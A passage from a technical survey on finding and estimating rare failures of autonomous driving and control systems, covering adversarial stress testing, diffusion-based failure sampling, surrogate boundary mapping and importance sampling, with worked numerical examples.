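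In this example the most likely failure is still useful because it shows the cause, a lasting offset in one direction. *Beyond the Design Point* (Broccardo and Royset, 2026) distinguishes two points for engineering structures in general. The most likely failure describes how a system enters failure, and the "mean failure point" represents its state once it has failed. When the boundary of the failure region is flat, as it is here, both points lie in the same direction from the origin.

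With a curved boundary, the most likely failure can point to the wrong cause. Suppose that another planner fails in two ways:

- It brakes too late if one particular reading is more than 4.5 standard deviations too high, which happens in about 3 runs in a million.
- It loses track of the vehicle ahead if the noise is unusually strong over the whole run, with a root-mean-square value above 1.2. This happens in about 45 runs in a million.

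The nearest failure of the first kind, a single bad reading, is 4.5 standard deviations from the origin, and the nearest of the second kind is 17. The probability density is therefore about 10^58 times higher at the first than at the second, but the first kind accounts for only 7% of failures. A search for the most likely failure would find the single bad reading and miss the other 93%.

*Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) describes a similar result by Katafygiotis and Zuev, who showed that in strongly nonlinear problems with very many inputs, the area around the most likely failure may contribute little to the failure probability. Flat boundaries are not rare, though. According to *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis*, the standard method, which assumes a flat boundary, may work well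 in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but it cannot show how accurate its answer is.

### Choosing each perturbation from the current state

If a tester can apply one of seven perturbations at each of 100 time steps, there are about 3 × 10^84 possible sequences. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, avoid working with whole sequences. They compute v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 if the run has ended safely. For any other state it is

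v(s) = Σ p(x | s) v(s′),

where the sum covers every perturbation x, and s′ is the state that x leads to. Computing v backward from the failures is called dynamic programming. The tester then starts a run and chooses each perturbation with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) v(s′) / v(s).

For example, suppose another driver has a 99% chance of carrying on normally, after which the chance of a collision is 0.1%, and a 1% chance of speeding up, after which it is 50%. Then v(s) = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006, and the tester should make the driver speed up in 0.005/0.006, or about 83%, of runs. This matches how often the driver would speed up at this point in runs that end in a collision without the tester's intervention. Corso and colleagues prove that runs generated this way follow exactly the distribution of failures. AST also chooses perturbations step by step, but it looks for the single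 most likely failure.

The method was tested on a car turning left onto a road where another car was approaching. Each car had 900 possible states, made up of 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and a turn signal that was on or off, so the pair had 810,000. Collisions occurred in 0.8% of random runs, 0.9% of runs using the cross-entropy method and 16.7% of runs using dynamic programming. With exact values of v, every run that could end in a collision would do so. Dynamic programming probably fell short of 100% because the grid of states was coarse and some starting positions made a collision impossible.

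This approach requires a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A learned planner that keeps the last two seconds of video in memory doesn't meet this requirement unless the tester adds that memory to the state, and the state would then be far too large to tabulate.

### Splitting a scene into pairs of vehicles

Five cars with 900 states each have about 6 × 10^14 joint states. Corso and colleagues therefore split the scene into four pairs, each with the tested car and one other. They solved each pair separately and combined the four collision probabilities in a weighted average. A neural network, trained on runs of the full scene, set the weights according to the situation and supplied a fifth estimate.

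The number of possible perturbations also multiplies with each added driver. Four drivers with seven options each have 2,401 joint options per time step. Corso and colleagues allowed only one driver to deviate at a time, which left 28 options. In the five-car scene, their method caused collisions in 22.2% of runs, compared with 0.11% for random runs and 0.27% for the cross-entropy method. Choosing perturbations uniformly at random caused collisions in 3.3% of runs, but those perturbations were much less likely. In one collision, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it.

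The method works best when one other vehicle causes the collision. If two drivers each independently pose a 10% risk, the total risk is 19%, but averaging the risks from the two pairs gives only 10%, and the network's own estimate has to make up the difference. The method also allows only one deviation per time step, so it cannot find failures that require two drivers to brake at the same instant. The tested car followed hand-written rules, as in the AST crosswalk studies.

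### Random subspaces and local regions

Bayesian optimisation, described in the previous section, predicts the margin of untested inputs with a Gaussian process. These predictions are poor when inputs have more than 15 to 20 dimensions, according to *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020).

*Bayesian Optimization in a Billion Dimensions via Random Embeddings* (Wang, Hutter and colleagues, 2013) proposes searching a random low-dimensional subspace instead of the full input space. With 200 inputs, a tester might draw a random 200 × 5 matrix A, search over vectors y of five numbers, and run the simulator on x = Ay. This works if the margin depends on only a few directions in the input space. If A has at least as many columns as there are directions that matter, and the inputs have no limits, the subspace contains an optimum with probability 1.

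In the first 200-input example, only one direction matters, the average, so a single random column should be enough if the tester can multiply it by any number she wants. The average of a random column is typically only about 0.07 away from zero, so she would have to multiply it by about 3.5 to reach 0.25. The individual noise values would then have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the largest would be around 10. If she limits each value to five standard deviations, a typical column can't produce this failure.

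*Re-Examining Linear Embeddings* describes how the original method deals with such limits. One way is to search four random subspaces separately, but the searches cannot share data, so this takes more runs. The failure in the example would also lie about 50 standard deviations from the origin, compared with 3.5 for the most likely failure. Random subspaces are therefore better for falsification than for finding likely failures. A tester who suspected a lasting sensor offset could choose that direction and search only over the size of the offset.

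Another approach keeps all the inputs but models only small regions. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) describes earlier studies that applied random subspaces and local regions to falsification. In the local version, each of several Gaussian processes models its own region, which expands when the search there succeeds and shrinks when it does not. A local model needs to be accurate only near its own runs. But the tester relies on the margin falling steadily towards a failure, and may miss a failure region with no near misses around it.

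### Searching a learned traffic model

A random subspace contains mostly implausible inputs. If the perturbation is the movement of ten vehicles, with two acceleration values per vehicle at each of 12 time steps, there are 240 inputs, and most combinations look nothing like traffic. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, trained a network on recorded traffic and searched its latent space. This is the space of short vectors, one per vehicle, that the network turns into movements. Their generator, STRIVE, works as follows:

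1. Take eight seconds of recorded traffic. Keep the first two seconds and find the latent vectors that reproduce the other six.
2. Turn the vectors into movements and run the planner among them.
3. Adjust the network's own prediction of the planner's path to match what the planner did. The prediction then serves as a stand-in through which gradients can pass, so the planner itself can be a black box.
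4. Change the other vehicles' vectors by gradient descent so that one of them approaches the planner's car. Penalise vectors that are improbable in recorded traffic, movements far from the original ones, and collisions among the other vehicles.
5. Repeat until a collision occurs, then search for a path that would have avoided it. If there is none, discard the scenario.

The rule-based planner under test collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. Rempe and colleagues found a safe path for 86.8% of those collisions. The search exposed a basic flaw: the planner could not change lanes. Many of the head-on collisions occurred regardless of its settings.

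Rempe and colleagues tested how much the traffic model contributed by comparing STRIVE with a search that changed one vehicle's acceleration directly. They ran the comparison on a simpler planner that replays the recorded drive. The direct search produced attackers that accelerated about twice as hard and left the road more often (16.5% against 10.8%). A smaller share of its collisions had a safe solution (73.4% against 83.5%). STRIVE's attacks were also more probable under the traffic model, but this is weak evidence because STRIVE optimises that probability.

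STRIVE penalises movement that is improbable under its traffic model. The model's training data contain no collisions, so a strong penalty would prevent them. STRIVE therefore reduces the penalty almost to zero for the attacker, which is the vehicle closest to colliding. The attacker still obeys the physics of a car, but its behaviour may be very rare.

### Training a diffusion model on ever closer misses

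The cross-entropy method fits a normal distribution to the worst runs. In high dimension, a distribution that treats every input as independent is too simple to represent patterns across time steps, while one that allows all inputs to be correlated is too hard to fit, since 200 inputs require 20,100 variances and covariances. As a compromise, *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses a mixture of distributions, each with correlations in only a few directions.

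Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the normal distribution with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts from random numbers and removes noise in many small steps until the result resembles its training data. Their algorithm, DiFS, trains the model to produce a perturbation sequence for any requested margin:

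1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run them, and train the diffusion model on the sequences and their margins.
2. Set a threshold that the lowest 50% of the margins fall below (30% in the hardest problem).
3. Ask the model for new sequences with margins between this threshold and failure, and run them to measure their true margins.
4. Lower the threshold in the same way, add the new runs to the data, and retrain the model on every run below the threshold.
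5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

In each of five problems, Delecki and colleagues compared the generated failures with 1,000 real ones from Monte Carlo simulation. Coverage is the share of these real failures with a generated failure close by. The table shows the two problems with the most inputs, a simulated lunar lander and an automatic system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive.

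| Problem and method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lander (400 inputs), DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lander, AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lander, cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 (1,200 inputs), DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16, AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16, cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, AST produced failures more often than DiFS, but they were nearly all the same, a problem known as mode collapse. DiFS used 100,000 simulations. The Monte Carlo comparison used two billion, which would take 520 days on one processor core.

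The failures were also simpler than the number of inputs suggests. Most of the lander's failures were of two kinds, in which a roughly constant error in its observed position and orientation made it drift to one side or the other. Neither the lander nor the F-16 system is a learned planner.

Like the cross-entropy method, DiFS depends on near misses that resemble failures. It also trains on sequences that earlier versions of the model generated, without correcting for how often the disturbance model would produce them, so it is not guaranteed to generate each kind of failure in the right proportion. Delecki and colleagues could check the proportions against real failures, but a tester whose random runs never fail has no real failures to compare against.

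Results from later work are more mixed. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the method to any starting position at an intersection, with one scenario for each road the other vehicle may come from:

| Other vehicle comes from | Collisions in random runs | Collisions with diffusion | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21% | 80% |
| East | 0.009% | 1.6% | 78% |
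| West | 0.002% | 0.9% | 43% |
| North | 0.08% | 0.5% | 90% |

The gain ranges from a factor of about 6 in the north scenario to about 150,000 in the south. In the west scenario, the model missed more than half of the known failures.

Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, first tried training one model on all four scenarios. Failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it missed those from the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but testers can only separate kinds of failure they already know about.

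### A commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues ran two directed searches, AST and DiFS, on their commercial truck planner in July 2026. The planner is not learned. It uses a hierarchy of rules to choose among candidate paths, then refines the result by numerical optimisation. However, both methods treat the planner as a black box and would work the same way on a trained network. Three of the nine authors work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that supported the study.

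At every time step in the cut-in scenario, the tester adds an error to the other vehicle's perceived position, along and across the road. With random errors, a car driven by a simple textbook rule collided in 40.1% of runs, but one driven by the commercial planner never did. The table gives the results for the commercial planner.

| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Average log-density of the noise in collisions | Computing cost per collision |
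|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none | none |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The test runs do not include the 1,000 training runs for each method. Warner and colleagues also tried 15 configurations of AST, with 300 runs each, before choosing one. AST's success depended heavily on these settings. Two of the four learning rates they tried produced collisions in 3% of runs, and the other two in 96%. Reducing the penalty for ending without a collision from 10,000 to 500 lowered the collision rate from 96% to 45% but made the noise much more likely. The 94.6% is therefore a poor measure of how fragile the truck is.

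Nearly all of AST's collisions followed one pattern. DiFS found far fewer collisions, but they were more varied and needed less extreme noise. The log-densities are only roughly comparable, because each is summed only up to the collision and the runs may differ in length. Warner and colleagues report that the noise in DiFS's collisions was about as likely as ordinary random noise. This is compatible with zero collisions in 2,000 random runs. In high dimensions, almost every noise sequence has a similar density, and those that cause a collision can be a tiny share of the total.

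Besides its nine collisions, DiFS produced ten near misses, in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Warner and colleagues classed a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s² to prevent it, which applied to four of the nine. That classification is open to doubt because the required braking rises as the gap closes. A truck closing at 10 m/s needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 20 m, but at 10 m/s² when it is 5 m. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so a planner that had braked earlier might have avoided some of the four. To find out, a tester would have to search for a safe response from an earlier point in the run.

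### What the failures had in common

Hundreds of failing noise sequences are hard to interpret, so Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to summarise 300 of AST's failures. This method describes each sequence as the average sequence plus multiples of a few fixed patterns, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between sequences as possible, the second captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The components had their largest values just before the collision, when errors mattered most. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

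They then grouped the failures into three clusters and converted the centre of each back into a noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they applied these three sequences to the original scenario and to similar ones, the truck collided every time. An engineer can therefore study three patterns instead of 300 and rerun them after each change to the planner.

For errors along the road, the first three components explained only 40% of the variance. This figure is hard to interpret because the analysis measures how failures differ from one another, not how they differ from safe runs. In the first 200-input example, the average of the inputs alone determines whether a run fails. Yet among 300 failing runs, the first three components would explain only about 5% of the variance and would describe irrelevant noise, while the cause would appear in the average failing sequence. A tester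 should therefore also compare the failures with runs that passed.

Some features of the eigenfailures come from AST rather than the truck. The collision requires an error to the left, but AST first added an unnecessary error to the right. Warner and colleagues call the patterns the system's underlying failure modes, which overstates the result because the patterns come from one search method whose results were mostly repetitive. The nine DiFS collisions would have been more representative but were too few for this analysis.

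Warner and colleagues did not test whether the failures also occur on the road. They also argue that a sensor meeting the accuracy requirement is at least as safe as the simulation, but they do not account for lasting errors. The noise model draws an independent error at every time step, whereas a badly calibrated sensor may be wrong by the same amount throughout a run. In the 200-input example, independent errors average more than 0.25 in about 2 runs in 10,000. If all the readings in a run share a single error with the same standard deviation of 1, the average exceeds 0.25 in 40% of runs, even though each reading is as accurate as before.

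## Mapping failure regions and estimating their probability

Even three hundred failing runs show only that a planner can fail, not how far each failure region extends or how often the planner would enter it in use. To find out both, a tester can map the region and add up its probability under the disturbance model. If there are too many inputs to map, the tester can estimate the probability directly from weighted random runs.

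### Fitting a surrogate to the boundary

Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process to look for the lowest margin. Moss and colleagues use one to locate the boundary between passing and failing inputs. Their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, needs only a pass or a fail from each run. For every untested input x, the Gaussian process predicts a failure probability f̂(x) and an uncertainty. Each round then adds three runs:

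- one where the uncertainty is greatest, in case there are failures elsewhere,
- one on the predicted boundary, where f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) is largest because f̂(x) = 0.5,
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, with likelier inputs chosen more often.

The first two choices also favour likely inputs in early rounds, but this preference fades so that later rounds cover the rest of the space. At the end, the tester lays a fine grid over the inputs (500 × 500 points for two inputs) and, without further simulation, adds up the probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure.

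Moss and colleagues tested what each kind of run contributes, using a problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each trial had 90 runs.

| Runs chosen by | Share of runs that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| Boundary and failure region | 44% | 25% |
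| All three | 30% | 4% |

The estimate from the variant that found the most failures was off by 22%, because a method that concentrates on known failures can overlook the second square. Using uncertainty alone gave an estimate almost as good as using all three together, but it found few failures for an engineer to study.

Their practical case was a neural network that detects the runway in camera images during landing. The two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, and the estimated failure probability was 0.58%. At that rate, random sampling would have produced about six failures in as many runs. The true probability is unknown, and if the surrogate's boundary is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, however fine the grid. Two of the four authors worked at Xwing, the company that funded the study.

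A grid of this kind is impractical for a planner with many inputs, so Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive importance sampling instead.

### Dividing the input space into boxes

A single Gaussian process fits poorly if the planner switches abruptly from one manoeuvre to another. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, divide the input space into boxes and fit a separate model to the margin in each:

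1. Start with one box that covers the whole space. Run the simulator at points in it, favouring those with a low predicted margin, and fit the model.
2. If the model's lower confidence limit for the margin is above zero throughout the box, label the box safe. If the upper limit is below zero throughout, label it failing.
3. Cut each remaining box along a randomly chosen input, and repeat the process in every piece.
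4. Spend some runs on labelled boxes, and withdraw a label if new results contradict it.
5. Stop when the budget runs out, every box has a label, or the unlabelled boxes reach a minimum size.

The result is useful even if no run fails. Khandait (2022) points out in *Inside the Box* that estimates for each box show a tester where a more exhaustive search would be worthwhile.

Part-X reports the share of the input space's volume that fails, which can be very different from the failure probability. Suppose the braking car's two errors, e and t, can each range up to six standard deviations either way. The failing region is a triangle that covers 24.5/144, or 17%, of this square. With limits of three standard deviations, the triangle covers 1.4% of the square. The failure probability under the disturbance model is about 0.02%. To get that figure from the map, the tester would have to weight each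 box by its probability.

Pedrielli and colleagues also derive bounds on how much of the space is mislabelled. The bounds require the margin to be smooth within subregions and the settings of each Gaussian process to be known. The main theorems also require the mislabelled volume to stay within a tolerance, and a separate lemma bounds the probability that it does.

Even when these assumptions hold, the bounds need many runs. The confidence for a box with n runs is 1 − δ, where δ is at least (2 ln n + 1)/n, and the combined confidence is the product of the confidences for all the boxes. With 50 runs in each of ten boxes, the combined confidence is at most 14%. With 1,000 runs in each, it is at most 86%. Splitting the range of each of 22 inputs in two produces more than four million boxes, each needing its own runs.

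### Describing failures as readable rules

A map of boxes is hard to read when there are more than two or three inputs. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead describes failures with rules in signal temporal logic, such as "the other car accelerates hard throughout the first 0.36 seconds". The algorithm starts with 1,000 random rules. It draws perturbation sequences that satisfy each rule, runs them, and scores the rule higher if the runs fail and their perturbations are likely. It keeps, recombines and mutates the best rules over 30 generations.

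The tested car followed hand-written rules and turned left across another car's path. From one starting position, the other car's hard acceleration in the first two time steps led to a collision in 96.8% of runs. From a second position, the cars collided in 99.4% of runs if the other car switched on its turn signal in the first step and then drove straight.

Rules like these also give a lower bound on the failure probability: the probability that a run satisfies the rule, multiplied by the share of such runs that fail. In Corso and Kochenderfer's disturbance model, hard acceleration and a false signal each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 per time step. Two steps of hard acceleration therefore have a probability of one in a million, so the first rule accounts for about one collision in a million encounters. The second accounts for about one in a thousand. An engineer would therefore fix the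 false-signal problem first, even though the two rules lead to collisions almost equally reliably.

The rule found for a car approaching a crosswalk is less useful. It requires a pedestrian to keep accelerating at exactly 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other. Every run under this rule ended in a collision, but any exact value has zero probability under a continuous disturbance model, so the rule describes one path and gives no bound. A tester would have to widen each value into a range and check how many runs still fail.

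### Isolated failures

Surrogates and boxes both rely on nearby inputs having similar outcomes. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) reports failures for which this may not hold. It tests two driving planners, one based on optimisation and one on a hand-written car-following rule. Both receive a list of detected vehicles, and the attack can shift, rotate or remove a vehicle in that list at any time step.

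The search first hides one vehicle for the whole run. If this causes a collision, the search shortens the gap in detection until the collision only just occurs. A random search then restores some of the missing detections with slightly wrong positions or angles. It keeps a change if the planner still fails and the change improves the perception score, a standard measure of how well the detected vehicles match the real ones.

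Before searching for attacks, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 runs per scenario with typical detector errors. The search still found failures in all five scenarios. In a left turn, a single missed detection and an average position error of 6 cm caused a collision, even though the perception score was 0.98 out of 1. Most attacks had perception scores above the 99th percentile of a leading detector's results on real driving data, so a good perception score does not rule out a planning failure.

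They then added random changes of increasing size to each attack. The share of runs that still failed dropped quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. They concluded that these failures are relatively isolated in the input space but have positive measure, meaning each failure region has some volume, so a random run could land in it.

The evidence that the failures are isolated is weaker than it looks. The random search keeps improving the perception score as long as the planner still fails, so it tends to end at the edge of a failure region. Where that edge is flat, about half of all small random changes would prevent the failure, even if the region is very large.

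The study also doesn't establish how often these failures would occur. The attacks had a high likelihood under a model of the detector's errors, but that likelihood is a density at a single point. The probability of failure also depends on the volume of all the failure regions, which Sadeghi and colleagues say cannot be computed in practice. They therefore can't show whether the total probability of failure exceeds a given safety threshold.

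A small failure region near ordinary conditions can add more to the failure probability than a large one far away. Suppose the braking car also fails within a disc of radius 0.05 standard deviations close to the origin. The probability of landing in this disc is about 0.05²/2, or 12 in 10,000, six times that of the main failure region. A tester who spread 400 runs evenly over three standard deviations either way would have only about a 9% chance of hitting the disc. If they all missed, every run around it would pass, and a smooth surrogate would predict with more certainty that the area was safe.

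Random runs from the disturbance model would hit the disc about once in 800 attempts, so 2,400 runs would have a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who relies on a surrogate should therefore also do some random runs and check whether the surrogate predicts their outcomes.

### From 490,000 runs to 400

Monte Carlo simulation needs no map and no assumption of smoothness, but it takes many runs. With failure probability p and N runs, the share of runs that fail has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

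√((1 − p)/(Np)).

A relative error of 10% requires N = 100(1 − p)/p runs. For the braking car, p = 2.035 × 10⁻⁴, so N is about 490,000, and about 100 of those runs fail. When failures are rare, a 10% error always takes about 100 failures, and halving the error takes four times as many. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that if failures become exponentially rarer while the number of Monte Carlo runs grows only polynomially, the probability that the relative error exceeds any fixed limit approaches 1.

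Importance sampling draws perturbations from a proposal distribution q(x), under which failures are common, instead of from the disturbance model's density p(x). Each failing run counts as w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs, N, estimates the failure probability.

For the braking car, a good proposal keeps the standard deviations and moves the means to the most likely failure. With the sensor error u and the brake delay v both measured in standard deviations, the means are u = v = 2.5, and half of the runs fail. The weight is

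w = exp(6.25 − 2.5(u + v)).

A run that only just fails has u + v = 5 and a weight of 0.0019. The number of runs required depends on the average of w² under the proposal, with passing runs counted as zero. Completing the square in the integral gives

e^12.5 × Φ(−5√2) = 268,000 × 7.69 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 2.06 × 10⁻⁷,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Subtracting p² = 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ leaves a variance of 1.65 × 10⁻⁷, or 3.98p². The relative error is then √(3.98/N), which is 10% at about 400 runs.

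Monte Carlo simulation takes about 1,200 times as many runs as this method here, but the ratio depends strongly on how rare the failure is. If the failure probability were 1 in 100 million, this method would take about 640 runs and Monte Carlo simulation would take 10 billion. Ratios reported for different systems are therefore hard to compare.

Many inputs need not be a problem. In the previous section's example with 200 noise values, the planner fails when their average exceeds 0.25. If the tester raises the mean of every value by 0.25, the calculation is the same as for the braking car, and 400 runs are again enough.

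Changing inputs in ways that have nothing to do with the failure is much worse. Suppose she instead doubles the standard deviation of all 200 values, as Corso and Kochenderfer did with their perturbations in a baseline for the crosswalk test. Each irrelevant direction then multiplies the required number of runs by about 1.5, for a total factor of more than 10³⁵. Their baseline is adequate for finding failures, which was its only purpose, but it would be useless for estimating a probability in 200 dimensions.

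A tester rarely knows where to centre the proposal, so adaptive importance sampling fits it to earlier runs. For example, the tester can use the final distribution from the cross-entropy method as the proposal. She should weight the runs by p(x)/q(x) when fitting each new distribution, or it will drift towards failures that are unlikely in use.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting avoids the need for a proposal by expressing a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the braking car, the stages could be:

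- One run in ten has a margin below 3.19 m.
- Of those, one in ten has a margin below 1.71 m.
- Of those, one in ten has a margin below 0.63 m.
- Of those, about one in five is a collision.

The tester starts with ordinary random runs and keeps those whose safety margin falls below the first threshold. She copies them and makes small random changes, accepting only changes that keep the margin below that threshold and occur in the proportions set by the disturbance model. She then measures what share of the new runs falls below the next threshold, and repeats the process until she reaches the threshold for failure. If the shares are 1/10, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/5, the estimated failure probability is their product, or 2 in 10,000. Estimating it with a 10% error would take about 12,000 runs in total if the runs in each stage were independent. In practice it takes more, because copies of the same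 run resemble one another.

Neural bridge sampling, which Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the sharp thresholds with a gradual sequence of distributions from ordinary runs to failing ones. It estimates the ratio of normalizing constants for each pair of neighbouring distributions, then multiplies these ratios to estimate the probability of failure. The estimate is more accurate when neighbouring distributions overlap, so a neural network transforms them to increase the overlap.

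In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) group this method with others that find failures through a series of small random changes. They consider such methods generally feasible only with few inputs, unless the tester knows the domain or can differentiate through the system.

### The failure region that no run reaches

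Suppose the braking car also fails when e + 20t is below −5 m, because it brakes so early that the car behind hits it. This second failure region is as likely as the first, so the true failure probability doubles to 4.1 in 10,000.

A tester who knows only the first region runs the same 400 simulations, centred on u = v = 2.5. The chance that any of them lands in the second region is about 3 in 10 billion. She will typically report a failure probability of 2.0 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 2.4. The true value is twice her estimate and lies outside the interval.

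The estimate is still formally unbiased because the proposal gives every input positive density. A run that landed in the second region would have a weight of more than 100 million, which offsets how rarely such runs occur, but a tester is very unlikely ever to see one.

The 400 runs do not reveal the problem. Half of them fail, the weights look reasonable, and further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Arief and Bai (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling on black-box systems can produce dangerous underestimates that diagnostics do not detect.

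Delecki and colleagues observed almost exactly this with a simulated pendulum that can fall left or right while a controller tries to keep it upright. In their version of the cross-entropy method, the proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points between trials. Running more trials would have made the result look more reliable without reducing this error.

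Splitting handles the two-sided braking car better if the margin covers both kinds of collision. The first batch then contains near misses on both sides, and copies of each are likely to survive to the last stage. Splitting would still miss the icy road from the earlier example, because runs on dry roads produce no near misses. A tester who suspects ice can simulate icy roads separately and multiply the share of those runs that fail by the probability of ice.

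### Choosing the proposal from the current state

In Delecki and colleagues' own method, the proposal depends on the state of the simulation. At each time step, a neural network takes the state as input and outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the method draws the next perturbation. The perturbations can therefore push the pendulum further in whichever direction it is already leaning, so a single proposal can cover falls to the left and to the right. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of the perturbation's density under the disturbance model divided by its density under the proposal.

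To train the network, the method keeps a set of runs and repeatedly tries to replace each with a new one from the current proposal. If the new run has a higher weight, it always replaces the old one. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal to its weight divided by the old run's weight. Because nearly all early runs are safe and would otherwise have a weight of zero, the training weights give partial credit for coming close to failure. The network then learns to generate runs like those in the set.

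The table gives the error of the estimated failure probability as a percentage of the reference value, averaged over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, along with the spread between trials.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −2 ± 13 |
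| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | 6 ± 10 |

The state-dependent proposal was clearly the most accurate. A fourth method, based on reinforcement learning, underestimated the probability by 91% on average for both aircraft systems. For the pendulum, Monte Carlo simulation would need about 14 million runs to match the 6% spread of the state-dependent proposal. The reference values come from only 10 million random runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 196 failures, which gives the reference value an uncertainty of 7%, so the state-dependent proposal's average error of −4% there may partly come from the reference.

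The car, the pendulum and the F-16 all follow hand-written rules, so these results do not show how well the method works on a learned planner. The tester also needs access to the simulator's state. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, proposes reusing estimates from earlier tests of the probability of failure from each state, since engineers repeat the tests whenever they revise the design.

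Feng, Sun and colleagues applied a related idea to traffic in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained simulated vehicles to act dangerously around the tested car at critical moments and to drive normally the rest of the time. Most moments in traffic don't affect safety, so they removed those from the training data. They used importance weights to correct for the added danger, and reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. As with the braking car, much of this speedup comes from how rare the crashes are.

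### Mixtures and upper bounds

If the tester knows both of the braking car's failure regions, she can cover them with a mixture proposal. She centres half of the runs on u = v = 2.5 and half on u = v = −2.5, and calculates every weight from the density of the whole mixture. With the same 400 runs, she can then estimate the total failure probability of 4.1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10%. To find the centres, she can start searches from different points or use a method such as DiFS, which is designed to generate varied failures.

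She can also draw a tenth of the runs from the unchanged disturbance model. This limits every weight to at most 10, whereas a run in an unknown region could previously have a weight of 100 million. But it does little to find the region, because 40 ordinary runs have less than a 1% chance of reaching the braking car's second failure region. If one did, it would add 10/400 = 0.025 to the estimate, about a hundred times the previous total, and the tester would at least notice a problem.

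A more reliable check is to make about 15,000 ordinary random runs. If there is a missed region as likely as the known one, these runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in it. Monte Carlo simulation needs far more runs, 490,000, for an accurate estimate. The check may still miss regions much less likely than the known one, but those would add less to the total failure probability.

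Arief and Bai propose estimating a bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. Their framework, Deep-PrAE, trains a neural network to separate failing from safe inputs. It then finds the dominating points of the learned failure set, which are the most likely failures in different parts of the set, and uses them to design the proposal distribution. The resulting guarantee, a "relaxed efficiency certificate", covers the accuracy of the bound.

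An upper bound obtained this way holds only if the learned set contains every real failure. If the network placed the braking car's boundary at u + v = 4.5 instead of 5, the estimate would be 7.3 in 10,000, which is more than three times the true value for the first region but still an upper bound on it. If the network placed the boundary at 5.5, or left out a region, the estimate would be too low.

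A tester who knows that larger errors are never safer can guarantee a large enough set. If a run passes, every run with smaller or equal values of both errors would also pass, so the tester can count everything not yet proven safe as a failure. This works for the original braking car, where more sensor error and more delay always reduce the margin. It fails for the two-sided version, because a passing run at u = v = 2 would imply that u = v = −3 is safe, but that run ends in a collision. Learned planners can also break the condition, as π0.5 did in Chen and colleagues' test with stray objects on the table.

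## Formal proof set against testing

The tester in the previous section could count untested inputs as safe only by assuming that larger errors are never safer. Formal verification does not need this assumption, because it tries to prove that the safety constraint holds for every input in a mathematically described set.

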